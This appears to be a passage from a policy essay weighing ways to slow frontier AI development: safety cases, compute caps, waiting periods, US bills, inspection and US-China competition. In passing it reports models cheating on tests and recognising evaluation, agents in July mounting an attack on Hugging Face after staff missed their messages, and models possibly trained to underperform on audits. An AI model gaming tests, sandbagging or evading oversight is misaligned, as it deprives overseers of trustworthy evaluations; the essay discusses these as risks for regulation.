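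By the end of November, the Project was arguing against this approach for now. Westover (2026) makes two main objections in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The first is that the approach would slow development too late, because a company could develop dangerous methods without releasing a dangerous model, and thieves could steal those methods. The second is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contestable judgments under great commercial pressure, so companies might carry on as before with official approval.

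Westover adds that vague standards leave room for favouritism between companies. Companies might also avoid tests in which their models could misbehave, since a bad result could stop their work. Instead of safety cases, Westover would for now bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cap research compute at either zero or a tenth of its level at the end of 2026.

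Carlsmith wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. The paper treats the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to restrain development as separate requirements for safety. A safety case makes restraint depend on evaluation, so if the evaluation is wrong, the restraint fails too. A compute cap works even when nobody can measure the risk, but it slows safe and dangerous research equally.

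The recent record supports Westover's view of what to do first. Models cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, monitoring is getting harder, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its tests were ambiguous. An auditor can count chips despite these problems. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission similarly limited the size of reactors until engineers had more experience, because a reactor's power was easier to measure than its chance of an accident.

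A cap does not itself show when it should end, so someone has to decide when it is safe to raise it. They will need the same science of risk assessment that safety cases need now. Lifland reports that Amodei instead leans toward blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety. That approach makes more sense for deciding when to loosen a cap than for deciding whether to have one.

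### Stopping altogether, or not slowing at all

Häggström thinks that none of these limits is enough. He compares AI development to a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, he wrote that slowing to 50 would not remove the danger: "You need to stop the car!" The November essay convinced him that Amodei was proposing to slow only to 85. He also thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

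The comparison to driving in fog depends on how far the driver can see. A driver who can see 20 metres ahead has to go slowly enough to stop within that distance, but one who can see nothing has to stop. AI companies have some visibility, since the July agents left detailed records of their reasoning, but the companies failed to understand those records for weeks. Later models may leave less to read, which would strengthen Häggström's case.

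*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting AI development across countries until it can continue safely, and calls this the only acceptable answer to the risk of an AI takeover. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the talks fail, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Lifland's reason is that making the risk very small would take many years, whereas Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could reduce it that far.

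On the other side, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. According to wolajacy, rapid progress depends on rising investment, which depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors, and the money might not come back. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) finds this kind of worry baffling, reasoning that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it, so a stop would probably not last extremely long.

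The historical record partly supports both. After 1974, American utilities went more than three decades without ordering a reactor that they later completed, although high interest rates and weak demand contributed heavily to the gap. Recombinant DNA research resumed after seven months and grew quickly. But that research needed little capital and frontier AI needs a great deal, so a long halt could drive investors away. That risk is much smaller for a waiting period or a cap that lets companies keep selling their models.

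The fear of lost momentum also weakens the overhang objection, because there will be no surge when the limit ends if investors have left and companies cannot restart. If companies can instead catch up within months, the pause has not ended progress. A critic can consider both outcomes possible, but they can't both be the likely result of the same pause.

Fist and Khan fall between these camps. They regard a general slowdown as a drastic step, because AI could bring new medicines and other large benefits. They would first set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. The government would then encourage companies that reached a threshold to move staff and computing power into safety research and useful products. This would do little harm if the feared acceleration never came, but someone would have to set the thresholds before knowing what automated research looks like.

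### Learning and correction

Collingridge would have asked how quickly people would discover that a limit was wrong and how easily they could change it. He would also have wanted them to learn something in the time the limit gave them.

| Design | What it could teach | How easy it is to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | How existing models behave and how to secure them, but little about stronger ones | Its costs show quickly, but lifting it at once may bring a surge |
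| Research compute cap | How far research speed depends on chips, from audited records | A regulator can raise or lower one number in small steps |
| Waiting period | How a new model behaves before it helps to build the next | A regulator can change the number of days, and an unnecessary wait costs little |
| Safety case | Most about a model's risks, if the evidence is sound | Nobody may notice a mistaken approval until it causes harm |

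By these tests, the waiting period is the best first step. The main doubt is whether 60 to 90 days is long enough to learn anything. A 38-day investigation like the one that followed the July alert would fit into a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one. But before that alert, OpenAI had taken at least seven weeks to discover the full extent of the problem. If it took that long to notice a problem with a newly trained model, a 60-day wait would be nearly over before the investigation began.

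A waiting period would not have prevented the attack either. It restricts the use of a finished model in research but allows testing, which is when the July agents did their damage. A compute cap might have reduced the number of agents, but it limits the total amount of research, not what each agent may do. Either design would need the security measures that OpenAI adopted afterwards.

A cap and a waiting period can also work together, because the cap still slows research if chips are the bottleneck and the wait still slows it if AI researchers are. Both would need trials before anyone relied on them. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a requirement to spend 5 to 20 per cent of computing power on published safety research, which is low enough that mistakes in the rules would do little harm. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a trial of a waiting period. Regulators would learn most from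 it if the company published how much its research slowed, which uses its staff found hard to classify and how often they asked for exceptions.

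## Who could enforce a slower pace: law, verification and rival states

Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it likes, and no rival has to copy it. Making every company slow down requires legal power and inspectors who can tell whether the companies comply. Even then, a government must consider what other countries will do in the meantime.

### What the US government can already do

The U.S. government has already stopped frontier models at least once. When Rep. Lieu's office announced a bill to require a shutdown switch for AI systems, it said the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities.

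Export law is much better suited to blocking the release of a model than to slowing research, because it governs foreigners' access to a technology, including, in some cases, access by foreign employees inside the United States. A company that trains a model in Texas and lets only its American researchers use it is not exporting anything. The government can act quickly under export law, since Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual rulemaking procedure and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company.

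Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for the military. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation, though it accepts that some of its proposals, and an agency able to compel audits, might need an act of Congress. A company that sued to block a slowdown would have a reasonable case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A general limit on AI research would surely be such a decision.

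A new law would take time to have any effect, because an agency usually has to turn it into detailed rules. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them and then defends the result in court. The Government Accountability Office examined sixteen federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, and the quickest about one. Agencies may skip the comments in an emergency, and Congress can write numerical limits into the law itself. But limits in a statute are hard to change, which is a serious drawback when nobody yet knows what they should be.

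### Why companies can't simply agree

Companies could act sooner than any regulator, but an agreement among them to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors agreeing to limit what they produce. Courts do not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense and said the argument should be made to Congress.

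The Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to hold back emission controls, and a 1969 settlement barred them from sharing research on the technology. The case is an uncomfortable precedent for a joint pause in AI research. A prosecutor could describe both as rivals agreeing not to innovate, even though the carmakers' alleged delay harmed the public and a pause might protect it.

Companies still have some legal options. Each may slow down on its own and say so publicly, and competitors may jointly ask the government for rules, as the signatories of the July statement did. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, though a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing. One section of the Defense Production Act protects government-sponsored agreements, and officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the covid-19 pandemic. A narrow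 exemption from Congress would be safer.

### Three bills

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise testing of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
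|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What the government can block | Models it finds unacceptably dangerous, judged against its own standards | Any release it has not approved | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
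| Power over pace | Limits on capability growth or on what goes into development | None specifically | None specifically |

MONITOR's licences would stop a company from selling a model, but not from using it to build the next one. SAFE comes closer to addressing this because evaluators would also test models before internal use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what the draft calls "inputs" to developing them. Chips are an obvious input, so this should cover a cap on research compute. It less clearly covers a waiting period, unless a court agrees that the model doing the research is also an input. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated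 AI research.

The wording seems to leave it to companies to propose the limits. If so, a lot depends on whether CAISI could reject a loose limit.

SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the AI Futures Project's example of full-speed development, AI goes from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually every mental task in the same length of time. If that period began when the bill became law, the government could stop companies throughout it but would have hardly any power to slow them. The sponsors describe the emergency power as a way to deal with "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An official would have to recognise such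 a danger in time, which OpenAI's own managers failed to do in July.

The legislation is not close to passing. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Congress can move quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks last summer. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led that version, has not formally joined the new one.

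A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track the extent to which AI systems do AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking would supply the measurements that both supporters and sceptics of a waiting period lack, though it would not itself slow development.

### The White House Accord, the states and Europe

The White House has moved faster than Congress, partly because its measures are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI in general. Amodei says the accord encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The administration's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December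 to hire external safety auditors. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so and to form internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

A company that misses either deadline breaks no statute, and neither deadline limits how much computing power it devotes to research or when it may use a new model. About two weeks before the Accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause warned senators that voluntary commitments extend only as far as companies allow. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for mandatory audits and binding standards set by the government.

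US states could do some of this themselves. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, and the AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals. It therefore matters whether a federal law overrides state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft, the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

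The European Union already has a binding AI law, though it mainly covers products. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Losing that market would be expensive, but the Act sets no limit on research, and an American company that used a model only internally would be largely outside its scope. The Commission can delay a model's release in Europe and make its developer manage the risks, but this does not slow the growth of capability elsewhere.

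### What an inspector would need to see

To check a compute cap, an inspector has to know how many chips a company has and what it uses them for. Outsiders can estimate the number. A few firms make nearly all advanced AI chips, so their sales records provide a starting total, and the largest data centres show up in satellite images, building permits and power contracts.

Smaller sites are harder to find. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres. A cap would give companies a strong incentive to hide that many chips. A company with a million chips and a 15 per cent limit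 may use 150,000 for capability research, so hiding another 30,000 would give it a fifth more computing power for that work.

Sales records may be unreliable too. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have counted every chip that Nvidia shipped there.

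Outsiders mostly can't see what the chips are doing. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers on a power meter. The AI Futures Project would therefore put auditors inside the companies to check that the answers go to customers and that nobody trains on them afterwards. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might suffice if penalties were harsh enough. Auditors would also test the company's unreleased models, because a sudden jump in ability could point to hidden computing. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests, but the Project expects auditors to catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and searching research records for evidence of it.

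An inspector can't tell from chips or electricity use whether a company is complying with a waiting period, because the same chips can run the old model or the new one. The inspector needs internal records showing when each model finished training, which model answered each request from staff, and whether the request was part of AI research. Even those records would miss some evasions. A company could train its old model on the new one's answers, giving it some of the new one's ability, or its engineers could use a rival's latest model. The rule would have to cover both. The Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

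Embedded evaluators are the most practical way to see such records, and METR has already had employee-level access at Anthropic. Other dangerous industries have similar arrangements. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the supervision of large banks and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at reactors, and it rotates them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

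A resident evaluator at OpenAI might have found the agents' messages in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. But some of OpenAI's own staff saw them then and the attack still happened, so evaluators have to understand what the records mean and be free to report their findings outside the company.

Enforcement also requires enough qualified staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory federal testing will be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch.

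### When slowing down alone makes sense

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to slow down or race. A disaster is worth 0 to both. Without a disaster, winning is worth 100, finishing level 70 and losing 40. The risk of disaster is 10 per cent if both slow down and 50 per cent if both race. The table gives one side's expected payoff under three assumptions about the remaining values.

| Choices | One racer: 30% risk | One racer: 45% risk | One racer: 30% risk, and losing is worth 80 |
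|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 63 | 63 | 81 |
| Race while the rival slows | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| Slow down while the rival races | 28 | 22 | 56 |
| Both race | 35 | 35 | 45 |

With a 30 per cent risk from one racer, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 35 instead of 63. People usually have this prisoner's dilemma in mind when they say nobody can risk slowing down, and escaping it takes an agreement with penalties.

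If a single racer creates nearly all the danger, each side does best by doing what the other does. Neither gains by cheating on a joint slowdown, so good verification may be enough without punishment. If losing is tolerable, slowing down is better even when the rival races (a tie is then worth 90). Amodei, who writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", evidently puts a low value on finishing second.

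A side that starts well ahead can also slow down without losing its place. Assume it would certainly win at full speed. Let *a* be its chance of avoiding disaster at full speed and *b* its chance if it slows, *f* the chance that slowing costs it the lead, and *L* the value of second place as a fraction of first. Slowing down is worthwhile when:

*f* × (1 − *L*) < 1 − *a*/*b*

In the AI Futures Project's example, careful regulation cuts the risk of AI takeover from 75 to 40 per cent, so *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.6. Slowing down would then be worth up to a 58 per cent chance of losing the lead, even if a rival's victory were as bad as an AI takeover. If regulation cuts the risk only from 10 to 5 per cent, the acceptable chance of losing the lead falls to about 5 per cent. Two people who agree about China can therefore still disagree about slowing down if one thinks AI is far more dangerous than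 the other does.

### How much of a lead there is to spend

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. If American companies stopped, it expects China to need about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A 60-day waiting period might delay superintelligence by about four months, which would just fit within the low estimate of the current lead. A compute cap that delayed it by a year would give China enough time to catch up even if it had to do so without new American work.

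Individual companies have less room to slow down, since their American rivals are usually only a few months behind. A national law that binds all of them would let each company slow down without falling behind the others, so the country could use its larger lead over rival states.

Slowing down might even lengthen the American lead over China. The Project thinks American companies are far from able to protect their models from a determined state, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after they built one. If the companies slowed research while rushing to improve security, China might steal less. This depends on whether the companies would use the time for security, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest they can.

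The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. These aims partly conflict, because access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for accepting inspections. But if the deal later collapsed, China would keep the chips.

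Cooperation between the United States and China is slight so far. In September 2026, during a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not by itself limit AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range missiles.

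Amodei's domestic plan would slow development only as far as the American lead allows. The AI Futures Project would also start with domestic measures, but it thinks they would gain a year or so at most unless China slows down too. It estimates that a year used wisely would reduce the risk substantially, but that an international agreement could provide years, perhaps decades, to set up and refine rules that are hard to get right. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks "very small" and regards a full stop as infeasible.

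In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty that shows how demanding an agreement could be. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, and would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored sites. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers build increasingly capable AI while staying below the limit.

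Inspectors would find states harder to check than companies, because a state can tamper with equipment or build a secret data centre. The AI Futures Project therefore wants engineers to develop devices that monitor data-centre networks, and ways to convert chips so that they can run models but not train them. Without such preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. The Project also proposes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the treaty fails while both sides have large stocks of idle chips, which shows that it expects little trust between them.

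### Regulatory capture and state power

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, usually by keeping out their competitors.

Anthropic's critics gained some evidence in October, when Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators,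 as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft put Anthropic's business interests first and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic replied that these were sensible policies it had advocated openly since June. On the question of pace, Hashim's argument is stronger. A model that helps build a more dangerous successor may pose no imminent risk itself, so the government could not have used the draft's blocking power to slow self-improvement. Amodei's essay a month later went much further.

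Whether a slowdown favours the leading companies depends on its design. A cap set at the same percentage for every company preserves the advantage of whichever owns the most chips. A waiting period slows most the company whose new model is best at research, so it would be an odd choice for a leader that only wanted to stay ahead, though it would also slow a rival that suddenly overtook it. High thresholds exempt small companies at first, but the limits would apply to a newcomer just as it began to catch up.

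The best reply to the charge is that many people who want binding rules don't sell AI. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September said companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" and wanted the government to set them instead.

That remedy would give officials a great deal of power. A government that must approve every release could delay those of a company it dislikes, or demand changes to a model's political answers. Its evaluators would also learn what the strongest models can do before the public did, and other parts of the government might want those abilities for surveillance or war. Supporters of regulation can point out that a handful of executives already hold comparable power without facing voters, but officials would not necessarily use it better.

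The AI Futures Project considers safety cases especially open to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A compute cap sets the same limit for every company, so favouritism would be easier to catch. Emergency halts need other protections, such as published reasons and quick court review. Congress could also make each halt order expire after a few weeks unless the commerce secretary renewed it, but the company would then have a reason to withhold evidence until the order expired.
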